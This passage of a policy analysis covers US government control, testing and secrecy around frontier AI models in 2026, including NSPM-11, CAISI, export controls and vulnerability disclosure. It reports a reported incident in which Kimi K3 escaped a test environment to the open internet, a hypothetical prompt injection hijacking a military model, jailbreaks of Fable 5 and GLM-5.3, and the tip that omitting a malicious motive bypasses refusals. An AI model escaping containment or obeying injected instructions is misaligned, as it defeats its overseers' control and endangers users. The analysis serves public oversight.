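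OpenAI may also depend less on written limits. Its planned "safety stack" could improve on Anthropic's approach by blocking requests that the company never hears about, whereas a usage policy on a classified network depends on the customer's honesty. But such safeguards will stay in place only if the customer accepts them, and a buyer that proposes minimal refusals is pressing for fewer of them. OpenAI's engineers on site might notice misuse, and any power they have to stop it may be set out in the redacted section.

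Amodei gave a harsher explanation in an internal memo that leaked to the press. He called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" and told employees that the department disfavored Anthropic for supporting AI regulation and not supporting Trump. He wrote as an angry competitor, but Lin's finding of retaliation partly supports him, since she concluded that public criticism drove the punishment. The D.C. Circuit, however, rejected the retaliation claim in the separate case before it. Only the full text of OpenAI's limits would show how much the two companies' terms differ.

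### What NSPM-11 requires

On June 5, 2026, Trump turned some of the Pentagon's demands into general policy. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), or National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), applies to the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and other agencies with national-security systems. It rescinds President Biden's October 2024 memorandum, which had assigned voluntary testing to CAISI. The new memorandum does not mention CAISI or the Commerce Department. It makes the director of national intelligence and the defense secretary, acting through the NSA's director, responsible for submitting standard test methods for national-security AI.

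Section 2(c) requires agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company has the capability to "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system that personnel depend on for their missions. The phrase "without Federal Government knowledge and approval" immediately follows "materially modify", and it is unclear whether it qualifies all of these actions or only modification. Under the first reading, a lab could keep an off switch if it agreed to use it only with the government's permission, but under the second it could not have one at all.

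Under either reading, the rule covers what a company is able to do as well as what it does. A lab that runs a model for the military on its own servers can always cut off access, even if it promises not to. The simplest way to comply is to deliver a fixed copy that runs on government machines, which Anthropic was already doing. On the facts Lin found, Claude Gov met the technical requirement of section 2(c) before Trump made it policy, and the contract remained in dispute.

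Section 3(b) directs agencies, as far as the law permits, to end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" at odds with the policies in section 2. This includes contracts on which the company is only a subcontractor. The memorandum does not specify how many incidents make a pattern, or whether insisting on a usage limit counts as such conduct. Section 2's other policies include bans on ideological bias and unlawful surveillance, so an agency has several possible grounds for ending a contract. The head of the buying agency decides, and the memorandum does not give the company a hearing.

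Agency heads may grant waivers of up to a year where they need the relationship for national security. Permitted reasons include "test and evaluation arrangements", the sharing of threat intelligence, and operational necessity. The agency head must report each waiver to two White House advisers within 30 days. The drafters evidently foresaw that the government might want to keep testing models from a company it had stopped buying from, which is sensible because the public would still be using those models. But such testing would depend on a waiver that the buying agency may grant, refuse or let lapse. CAISI's voluntary agreements probably fall outside the rule, because Commerce is a civilian department and the rule covers contracts for national-security systems. But CAISI relies on defense and intelligence specialists who work for agencies that are subject to the rule.

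### When a lab finds a flaw in a fielded model

A lab might discover that instructions hidden in a document can take over its model, much as CAISI found with ChatGPT Agent. If military planners were using the same model on a classified network to summarize captured documents, an enemy could plant such instructions in those documents.

The lab can fix its public service on its own. Before fixing the military copy, it has to tell the department, which would satisfy the "knowledge" half of the rule. If the fix is a filter around the model, someone must decide whether adding it is a material modification. NSPM-11 does not define that term, so a cautious lab would ask for approval. If the fix requires changes to the model itself, the lab has to train a replacement, and the department has to test it before deploying it. NSPM-11 sets no deadline for approval and has no emergency exception.

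The department has good reason to want a say in when suppliers alter its systems, and a rule that let them do so whenever they felt alarmed would be reckless. A hurried patch can break something else, and a unit that needs the system immediately may be safer with a known flaw than with an untested change. Commanders may also know of a workaround, such as keeping outside documents away from the model.

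If the lab thinks the model is too dangerous to use at all and the department disagrees, the lab can warn the department but cannot withdraw the copy. The lab could refuse to support the system, but the agency might count the refusal toward a pattern of conduct. The department might also see no need for some repairs, because a military hacking unit can use behavior that counts as a safeguard failure in the public model.

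Delay on the military side could also affect the public. When a lab patches its public model and explains why, it tells attackers what to try against any copy that still has the flaw. If the military copy's patch is still awaiting approval, the lab has a reason to keep quiet, and its other customers learn less about a danger they faced. Contracts could reduce these problems by setting a deadline for urgent decisions and naming an official who can suspend use. The public version of NSPM-11 does neither. It defines "AI incident response", which includes repairing malfunctions and recovering from attacks, but never uses the term. The term may have been meant for the classified annex, which was due within 90 days.

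### Who should set the limits?

The Pentagon's case begins with accountability. Voters choose the president and Congress, Congress passes laws on war and surveillance, courts interpret those laws, and commanders answer for breaking them. If AI labs, whose chief executives are unelected, can forbid lawful uses of their products, they hold a share of military power that voters cannot take away, and each lab may forbid different uses. A company with politics opposite to Anthropic's could use the same power to block an operation that Anthropic's admirers would support.

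"Mass surveillance" has no obvious boundary, and an officer should not have to guess in the middle of an operation how a company's lawyers would interpret the term. Michael told the court that in December 2025 Anthropic suggested the department could call in real time to request an exception. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but a military planner could reasonably hear it as a private company asking to approve operations. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty this creates when a mission depends on the supplier. A Lawfare analysis that found serious legal problems with Hegseth's actions still granted that Claude raised real concerns about the supplier's reliability.

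This argument is strong, but "lawful" is a less independent standard than it sounds, because the Pentagon writes some of the rules it promises to obey. Its Directive 3000.09 contains some of the rules on autonomous weapons, and NSPM-11 ordered the defense secretary to update that directive within 90 days. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that Congress should settle the questions of surveillance and autonomous weapons. Clear statutes would weaken the case for private limits, since companies would no longer be filling a gap in the law.

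The opposing argument is that the government's response could discourage labs throughout the industry from keeping safety limits. A lab that keeps an unpopular limit expects to lose some sales, and the Pentagon's prototype contract was a small part of a leading lab's revenue. The government's response made keeping such a limit far more expensive. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 and between half and all of its revenue from defense contractors and related clients. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with concerns, and one partner replaced Claude with a competing model on a Food and Drug Administration contract unrelated to weapons.

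Other labs now have to consider how the military might respond if they tell it, or say publicly, that a model is unfit for some task. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that the appeals ruling could make contractors more careful about publicizing disputes with the department. That would matter for testing even if no lab changed a safeguard, because outsiders often learn about a model's weaknesses only when its maker discloses them.

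Employees at rival companies made a similar point. OpenAI and Google staff filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the appeals court, writing in a personal capacity. In the San Francisco case, 38 people who work at major AI companies warned that the measures would "chill open deliberation" among the people best placed to see how the technology could go catastrophically wrong. Their warning is more credible because they were supporting a competitor against a customer their own employers wanted to keep. Their employers still signed agreements with the Pentagon.

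There is some evidence that the deterrent has limits. Anthropic kept both restrictions, and the government kept discussing Anthropic's new Mythos model with the company during the lawsuit. OpenAI still says publicly that it has similar restrictions. The government also pointed to reports that Anthropic's revenue was rising in spring 2026, but Lin gave them little weight because her injunction was protecting the company by then.

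The two arguments are more compatible than the litigation suggests. If the government buys from another supplier, it keeps full control of its operations and the lab loses only a customer. Anthropic offered to leave on those terms, and Lin's ruling allows the Pentagon to insist on them. The case for elected control does not require the government to discourage unrelated companies from dealing with the supplier. The D.C. Circuit's decision makes it harder to separate dropping a supplier from penalizing it, because a department may now cite a supplier's restrictions as part of the reason for declaring it a security risk. A lab whose own tests show that a model is unsafe for some military use would have to weigh that possibility before putting the finding in a contract.

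## Secrecy and political control over test results

If labs become more cautious about disclosing their models' weaknesses, the public will depend more on what government testers publish. In 2026 CAISI lost two directors in about three months, and administration officials told it to stop releasing its assessments. It kept publishing reports on Chinese models anyway, but has not published a report devoted to an American model since the Biden administration.

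### What classification takes away

To judge a test, outsiders need to know how the testers ran it, what score they count as dangerous, and how the model scored. Executive Order 14409 classifies the NSA's benchmark and its threshold. The White House also did not disclose the metrics for the voluntary testing framework it finished in August, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026).

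Some figures that CAISI did publish show why the method matters. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (July 2026) reported the scores of three American models on two hacking tests. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measures how far the model gets toward a working attack. CTF-Archive is a set of 285 security puzzles.

| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive |
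|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Anthropic's Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |

Mythos Preview scores far higher than GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench, while GPT-5.5 scores slightly higher on CTF-Archive, a difference that could be due to chance. An agency could justify using either test, but its choice would affect which company faced more scrutiny. If the agency kept that choice secret, outsiders could not question it.

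The threshold matters just as much. If it were 40% on ExploitBench, GPT-5.5 would be a covered frontier model and Opus 4.8 would not, although their scores are less than three points apart. At 45%, only Mythos Preview would be covered.

Even a published result can mislead if its test method isn't described. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, completed "The Last Ones", a simulated company network, in one of ten attempts. That result sounds more alarming to a reader who doesn't know that the network has no defenders.

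Publication also lets readers catch ordinary inconsistencies. CAISI's July report gives GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, a score of 21.4% on ExploitBench, while the Kimi K3 assessment gives it 24%. A change in the test setup could explain the difference, but the later assessment does not mention one. The gap is too small to affect the conclusions, but if the test were classified, only a few people could notice a larger gap.

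Some people at the lab could check the government's results, since they know the model and can run other tests on it. But the lab may not see the full assessment if Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, is right that the NSA's director decides when to share it. Officials with the right clearance can check the work, and members of the congressional intelligence committees can ask for briefings. But they cannot repeat classified findings to voters, and few have the technical staff to challenge a test's design.

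Outside researchers can't repeat a classified test. A hospital choosing between two models can't use the results, and foreign governments learn only what the US government decides to share. Britain is better placed than most, since UK AISI tests many of the same models and has an agreement with CAISI to share research and testing.

### What happened at CAISI in 2026

In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as director of CAISI after four days. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) initially reported that he would leave CAISI altogether, but a correction withdrew that detail. According to Transformer, people attributed his removal partly to the administration's antipathy toward Anthropic, which was suing the government at the time. If that explanation is right, a lab's standing with the White House affected who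 ran the agency that tests its models.

In May the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about CAISI's testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI without explanation. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) had already covered the announcement of the agreements, but their texts were unpublished, and the removed section was one of the few official descriptions of what they allow.

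In June, officials directed CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the new executive order, according to a June 9 Wall Street Journal story that cited unnamed sources. Gizmodo's summary of the story named National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of those officials. The Journal linked the decision to concern that models such as Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI was to keep testing models and working with other agencies. Some officials thought the order assigned a new group to do work that CAISI was already doing.

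CAISI's findings also seem to have had little effect on government decisions. The Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. CAISI had apparently tested the model only days before it went offline, but Transformer reports that the outcome depended mainly on a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. Without a published assessment, outsiders cannot compare the decision with the evidence officials had.

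Chris Fall, who had replaced Burns, resigned in July after about three months. Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, became acting director and still held both posts in November.

By then the White House had taken a larger role in CAISI. In October The Information reported that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser. According to Reuters' summary, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited the two men to co-manage CAISI about six months earlier, around the time of Burns's removal. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

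On November 8 the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, reported that CAISI officials "recently were asked to informally report" to a White House office. It cited two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff from repercussions. The AP also reported that critics feared the center's findings "could be altered or muted" to please the tech industry. The leadership changes are public, but the claims about the publishing instruction and the informal reporting rest on anonymous accounts, although the October report makes the informal reporting more plausible.

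### What stopped, and what continued

The AP story's further report that CAISI had "stopped publishing its research" is too broad. NIST's list of the center's publications includes three assessments of Chinese models released after June 9, along with advice on preparing for incidents during AI training and testing. The center is also taking comments until February 2027 on a draft guide to measuring uplift.

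These are the model reports on the list since the center became CAISI in June 2025:

| Date | Model | What CAISI published |
|---|---|---|
| September 30, 2025 | Several DeepSeek models | A comparison with American models, including on security and censorship |
| November 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | An evaluation |
| May 1, 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | An evaluation |
| July 17, 2026 | GLM-5.2 | A 21-page report with named American models for comparison |
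| July 23, 2026 | Kimi K3 | A short joint assessment with UK AISI |
| September 17, 2026 | GLM-5.3 | An assessment of its cyber abilities |

All of them concern Chinese models. The latest report on the list devoted to an American model is a joint pre-deployment test with UK AISI from the Biden administration. The June instruction made the new testing agreements less likely to lead to a regular series of reports on American models, though no such series existed before it.

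The pause lasted less than six weeks for Chinese models. CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on July 8 and released it on July 17 (CAISI, 2026). The public knows about the instruction only through unnamed sources, so it is unclear whether officials made an exception for Chinese models or never meant to include them.

The reports' coverage of censorship did change. In its AI Action Plan, the administration had told CAISI to test Chinese models for censorship and publish the results "as appropriate", and the 2025 DeepSeek evaluation covered the subject. The GLM-5.2 report has sections on general ability, hacking, resistance to hijacking and safeguards, but none on censorship or propaganda.

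Concern about cyber and biological misuse cannot explain that gap, because a score for how often a model repeats Chinese Communist Party positions would not help anyone build a weapon. CAISI also kept publishing findings that might help an attacker a little, such as which freely available model is best at building exploits. Staff shortages or a change of priorities could account for the missing section.

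CAISI also became less willing to identify American models. Its GLM-5.2 report gave scores for Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 by name. Six days later, its Kimi K3 assessment reported only averages for "the most cyber-capable U.S. models". On the simulated network, these models reached an average of step 28.5 of 32, while Kimi K3 reached step 17. On ExploitBench, they averaged 76.2% against Kimi K3's 32.2%, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

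Leaving out the models' names may have done little to hide their identities. In the assessment, one top model completed the network in six of ten attempts, the same result that Anthropic had published for Mythos 5. The match could be a coincidence, but it gave anyone trying to identify the models a useful clue.

### Why Chinese models get more publicity

Part of the difference comes from how CAISI gets the models. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, so CAISI could download it and run it on its own servers without promising Z.ai the confidentiality it promises American labs.

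But this means CAISI publishes most about the models that others can easily test. Anthropic ran its own tests of GLM-5.3 when Z.ai released it, and Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Japan's AI Safety Institute found in a detailed report published on October 30 that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). CAISI is among the very few who can test an American closed model with its outer safeguards switched off, but it has stopped attaching names to those results.

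CAISI's political position may also play a part. Its September 2025 evaluation found that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. According to NIST, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced on its release that "American AI dominates". The finding may well be right, but the Commerce Department has an interest in it because its job is to promote American business. Publishing evaluations only of foreign competitors makes CAISI look less neutral, even if each report is accurate.

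Budd defended the work, arguing that CAISI's research on DeepSeek's security flaws helps developers and businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. His argument is stronger if CAISI's reports are fair, and the GLM-5.2 report mostly seems to be. CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai recommends for mathematics, and scores were 5–10% lower without it. It reported that GLM-5.2 beat both Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 on one mathematics test, and that no publicly available attack had hijacked the model. It also checked its setup by reproducing some of Z.ai's published results.

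Z.ai ranked its model GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding ability. CAISI replied that the model had done much worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a software test. CAISI wrote the test and kept it private, so Z.ai cannot check the claim.

British results broadly support CAISI's estimates of the American lead. UK AISI found GLM-5.2 about as good as Opus 4.6 on narrow hacking tasks, which matches CAISI's estimate, and about as good as the older Opus 4.5 on longer simulated attacks. It put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the closed frontier. CAISI had estimated a lag of about eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. CAISI's estimates for GLM-5.2 did not stand out from the British ones, as they should have if CAISI were exaggerating the American lead.

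### Two letters from Congress

In a June 26 letter to Cairncross and Kratsios, Budd asked them to let CAISI continue its work alongside other agencies and, "to the extent possible, allow its research to be published" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He accepted much of the security argument, calling the NSA's expertise critical and warning that adversaries could steal American technology or plant malicious instructions and bad data in AI systems. He wrote that the NSA and CAISI should work together and that publishing would help American researchers as well as the government.

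Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China, was more critical. In a letter of August 13, released by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026), he asked Lutnick to answer four questions by September 1:

- Why did the White House oust Burns and Fall, and why did officials remove the documents on testing agreements and block the assessment reports?
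- How does the department respond to Kimi K3's security problems, and how will it prevent similar incidents with later Chinese models?
- How will it measure and reduce the risks of Chinese open-weight models while CAISI has no permanent director?
- Will CAISI test future Chinese models for propaganda, disinformation and censorship?

In his first question, Khanna assumes that the White House forced Fall out, although he writes earlier in the letter that Fall resigned. His second question refers partly to an August incident in which Kimi K3 escaped a test environment and reached the open internet.

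Neither man could compel a reply, since a single senator and a committee's senior minority member have no subpoena power of their own. Later events showed the answers to some of Khanna's questions. CAISI assessed GLM-5.3 in September without a permanent director, and its announcement concerned cyber abilities, as the Kimi K3 assessment had. The October explanation about coordination problems covered the move to the White House but not the publishing instruction. When the AP asked specific questions about CAISI in November, the White House did not answer them and instead sent a general statement about the new Super Intelligence Force and a planned report on AI risks.

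### The case for keeping results secret

A full account of a model's abilities could guide an attacker. If testers described how a model had combined several security flaws to take over a server, readers could copy the method. A report on biology tests that marked which of the model's answers were correct could be worse, because a would-be weapons maker often can't tell good advice from bad. Classified tests may also draw on what the NSA knows about foreign hackers, and publishing the tasks could show those hackers which of their techniques the agency has discovered.

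Confidentiality also helps testers get access. Labs take part voluntarily, so a lab that expected its worst results to be made public might share less or drop out.

These reasons justify withholding some details, but not everything. The GLM-5.2 report shows how much testers can publish without giving instructions for misuse. CAISI reports scores on ExploitBench but not the exploits the model wrote, and the flaws in that test already have patches. It describes its 30 malicious cyber requests only by general topic. Its jailbreaks came from public sources. For biology, it measured whether a model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were accurate, which a weapons maker would most want to know.

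CAISI's combined scale reveals even less. It merges results from many tests into one score, so readers can see how quickly hacking ability is rising without seeing any of the tasks. A 400-point gain means ten times the odds of solving a task. If one model solves half of a set of tasks, a model 400 points lower would solve about 9% of them.

The report does contain one hint useful to attackers, which is to leave the motive out of a request. GLM-5.2 refused most requests that stated a malicious purpose, but never refused any of ten exploit-building tasks that didn't state one. Anyone with a copy of the model could discover this quickly, and businesses considering the model have good reason to know it.

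If publishing that much about GLM-5.2 is acceptable, a similar summary of an American closed model does not seem too dangerous. An American lab, unlike Z.ai, can fix a weakness in its own service before the government publishes the summary. OpenAI and Anthropic have already released more sensitive information themselves, when they described how government testers had broken their safeguards.

A short summary could give the test date, the model version, its general performance in each area, and whether the lab had fixed any serious flaws. It should leave out jailbreaks that still work and technical answers about weapons. Testers might sometimes need to delay publishing it, especially for an unreleased model that thieves would want to steal. Outsiders still could not check a classified method, but they could see whether the government's public decisions fit its own results.

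The argument that labs would withdraw access if results were published is harder to test. Anthropic and OpenAI have published unflattering UK AISI findings in their system cards, so publicity does not always have that effect. But the labs wrote those documents, and they might object more to a government summary whose wording they did not control.

### What CAISI might gain from the White House

Some people argue that CAISI's closer ties to the White House could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money, according to the AP. The argument about influence is reasonable, given CAISI's weak position in 2026. No lab or federal official has a legal duty to follow its advice, and it had only a marginal role in the decisions about Mythos, Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Its officials might have more effect if they worked beside the people making such decisions. The argument about money is weaker,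 since a permanent increase would have to come from Congress.

A testing institute can be close to political leaders and still publish, as UK AISI does. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. Its interim director, appointed in September 2025, was previously chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency. The institute has published comparisons that name American models, and labs have credited it with finding flaws in their products.

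CAISI's move is riskier because Cairncross, who helped stop the center's public reports in June, would oversee three of its senior officials under the October plan. Those officials could have more influence inside the government while the public learned even less about what they found. Bills in Congress would write CAISI's duties into law, but for now the administration can change its leadership, reporting line and publishing rules without a vote.

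## Early and exclusive government access to powerful models

Withholding a test result deprives outsiders of information, but getting a model before anyone else, or a version with fewer limits, also gives officials abilities that outsiders lack. In 2026 the US government had early access to models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and for 18 days it imposed controls that took two of Anthropic's models off the market.

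### Three forms of privileged access

Early access lets the government use a model before the public can. The NSA might learn from a published score that a model is good at finding flaws in browsers, but it needs the model itself to look for flaws in its own networks or in a foreign ministry's. Much of this advantage disappears when the model is released and others can run the same searches, though the agency keeps whatever it has already found.

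If an agency kept a safeguard-free copy of a model that it had received for testing, it could continue to use that copy after the public release to produce working attacks that the public version refuses to write.

Exclusive early access gives the government an advantage over everyone who has to wait, including domestic companies, researchers and rival states. It also lets officials influence who else gets the model, which they can't do with a test result, even a secret one.

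An agency can have all three at once, and limiting one may not limit the others. For example, a fixed release date ends early access but doesn't require anyone to delete an unprotected copy.

In May 2026, some officials were pushing for a system that would give the government early access to new models but no power to block their release, according to a New York Times report relayed by Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*. Such a system would protect the public only if early access led to repairs or better safeguards. It would be useful to an intelligence agency even without those changes, and not only for hacking. The NSA's cybersecurity chief expects AI to help analysts sift large stores of data "much faster" than the days or weeks it now takes, DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*.

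Three cases from 2026 show how the government got privileged access or restricted other people's:

| Case | Who decided | Legal power | How long | Part played by testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA use of Mythos Preview | Anthropic chose who received the model; nobody has disclosed who approved the NSA's use | None cited in public | Reported on April 19; end date unknown | Unclear |
| Export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick | Export control law | June 12 to June 30 | CAISI tested the models before and during the controls, apparently with little influence on the decision |
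| Limited release of GPT-5.6 | Two White House offices asked, and OpenAI agreed | None; it was a request | June 26 to July 9 | CAISI tested the model during the delay |

### The NSA and Mythos Preview

In April 2026, while the Pentagon was trying to cut Anthropic off as a supply-chain risk, two unnamed sources told Axios that the NSA was using Mythos Preview, Anthropic's most powerful model at the time. One of them said other parts of the Defense Department were using it too. Reuters could not immediately verify the story (*National Security Agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports*, 2026), but later reporting also described the NSA trying out the model.

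Anthropic had limited Mythos Preview to about 40 organizations and had named only 12 of them. The NSA did not need a special legal power to accept the model. It is less clear how the NSA's use of the model fitted with the Pentagon's position, because one of the Pentagon's two supply-chain designations was still in force and neither agency explained this. Meanwhile, the White House was discussing wider federal use of the model with Anthropic, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026).

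Axios could not establish what the NSA was doing with Mythos. Most other organizations using it looked for weaknesses in their own systems, and the Times later reported that the NSA was also checking how well Mythos found weaknesses in foreign networks. This work could be an evaluation, preparation for an operation, or both. The case shows that a security agency can get a restricted model directly from a lab, without a testing program, even while its parent department is telling a court that the lab's products endanger national security.

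Axios reported that the NSA's British counterparts have said they have access to Mythos through UK AISI, the country's AI testing institute. This is the most direct public evidence that a tester's access can extend to intelligence agencies, although it does not show that the agencies used the model for spying.

### The export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5 on June 9. Three days later, it received a letter from Lutnick requiring a license before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, as it explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

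The letter was an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs an export license for something it could previously supply without one. The Commerce Department has often sent such letters to chip companies about particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

Lutnick relied on two powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A Commerce regulation lets officials require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Lutnick wrote that officials feared this would happen, according to a Reuters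 story in the Miami Herald.

Mayer Brown, a law firm, thinks the fear had some basis but finds several weaknesses in the legal argument. Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. For years it had advised companies that using software remotely was not an export. A bill in Congress would give it power over remote access, which suggests it may not have had that power. It had also never used the military-intelligence rule to cover every foreign person in the world. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Ten days before Lutnick's letter, Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which disclaims any new licensing requirement, but Commerce imposed one under a different law.

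The trigger was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company then ran the same tasks on other models and found that weaker ones identified the same flaws. Every model it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the demonstration. Anthropic was defending its own product, but this was the right comparison to make, because a jailbreak matters much less if the attacker could get the same help from a model already on sale.

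Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at Commerce, gave Congress a different account in July. He said the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". S&P Global (2026) reported that he pointed to CAISI when asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis. According to Transformer, CAISI's director had reportedly been briefed on the model's abilities, but the center's tests seem to have had little influence on the outcome. Kessler also said that the State, Defense and Energy departments did not have to approve the letter. Without seeing the assessment, outsiders can't tell whether CAISI found a danger that Anthropic had missed.

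On June 26 Lutnick exempted certain "trusted partners" and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the Mythos 5 restriction. He lifted the license requirement for both models on June 30, in a letter quoted by Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless coding requests. CAISI also tested the new safeguards. Because Anthropic built them during the shutdown, the government's testers very probably had access to Fable 5 while ordinary customers did not.

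Fable 5 became available to the public again on July 1. Mythos 5 returned to a group of government-approved American organizations, and Anthropic was still coordinating with officials on access for its other partners, including foreign ones. The government therefore still influenced who could use Mythos 5 after its formal legal control had ended.

Anthropic also pledged to give officials expanded early access to important new models and their safeguards, assign staff to work alongside government testers, and provide computing power for government research. Some of this extended work that had been going on for almost two years. But the process in Trump's order is hard to call fully voluntary after Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow it.

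### The delay of GPT-5.6

While Anthropic's models were still restricted, two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source attributed the request to the model's "Mythos-like" abilities. Lutnick, who had discussed the model with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it.

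Officials cited no law. OpenAI agreed to start on June 26 with a limited preview for roughly 20 partners, according to Quartz (2026). Axios described the partners as government-approved, while OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes them only as partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". A lab that tells officials who its customers are keeps more independence than one that asks permission to serve them.

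CAISI tested the model during the preview, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. A source told Axios on July 7 that the administration had approved the release, and OpenAI released the model on July 9. A White House official denied any approval, saying, "No such permission is required or granted." The law did not require permission, but OpenAI held back a finished model for 13 days at the government's request, two weeks after the government had forced a competitor to withdraw one.

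Testing was more orderly here than in Anthropic's case, because CAISI examined the model before its public release. But the public does not know what CAISI found or whether any result could have stopped the release. OpenAI's own tests had put GPT-5.6 below the company's critical level of cyber ability. The model found bugs and some building blocks of an attack in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but did not put together a complete attack by itself. OpenAI accepted the delay but argued that such a process should not become the default, because it kept good tools from cyber defenders and others.

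### Report the flaw or keep it

When a model finds an unknown flaw in widely used software, its user can report the flaw so that the software's maker can repair it, which protects everyone who installs the repair. An intelligence agency can instead keep the flaw secret and use it to break into a target's computers. It can't fully do both, because a repair that protects American hospitals also protects the foreign ministry the agency wants to spy on.

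Keeping a software flaw secret has been valuable. According to Wired-Gov's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence*, an attack that exploits an unknown browser flaw can cost from a few hundred thousand to several million dollars, and RAND found that such exploits stayed useful for an average of 6.9 years after someone privately discovered them.

AI changes both sides of this calculation. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* reports that an AI model first discovered an unknown flaw in 2024, and that reports of such finds came in ones or tens through most of 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 found more than 500 after its release in February 2026, and Mythos found thousands. *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes the cryptographer Matthew Green's argument that governments could run short of flaws to exploit if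 software companies use AI to find and repair them first. Scarcity would make each remaining flaw more valuable to an agency. But another model could probably find the same flaw, so it is less likely to stay secret for seven years. An agency with early access therefore has a reason to use the flaws it finds quickly, before the model's public release lets others find them.

The US government decides which software flaws to keep secret through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process ("equities" are the interests that agencies have in a flaw). The White House published its charter in November 2017. An agency that learns of a new flaw that is not publicly known submits it to a secretariat at the NSA, which notifies the other agencies. A review board then decides, by vote if its members can't agree. Its members include the Defense Department and the CIA, which may want to exploit the flaw, and the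 Commerce, Treasury and Homeland Security departments, which have more reason to want it fixed. The board considers how widely people use the software, how much harm an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and how useful it is for intelligence or law enforcement.

The charter says that disclosure is in the national interest in the vast majority of cases, and every year the board must reconsider each flaw it keeps secret. The board can also choose a middle course, such as telling people how to protect themselves without revealing the flaw. But the charter also says that agreements with private or foreign partners may restrict what the government can disclose. It is unknown whether the labs' confidential testing agreements contain such restrictions.

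The charter's definition doesn't depend on who or what found a flaw, so flaws found by AI should go through the same process. Little is public about what happens to them in practice. In *After the Flood*, Healey and Daniel (2026) argue that the process needs to change because AI will find so many flaws. Michael Daniel oversaw the process as President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator.

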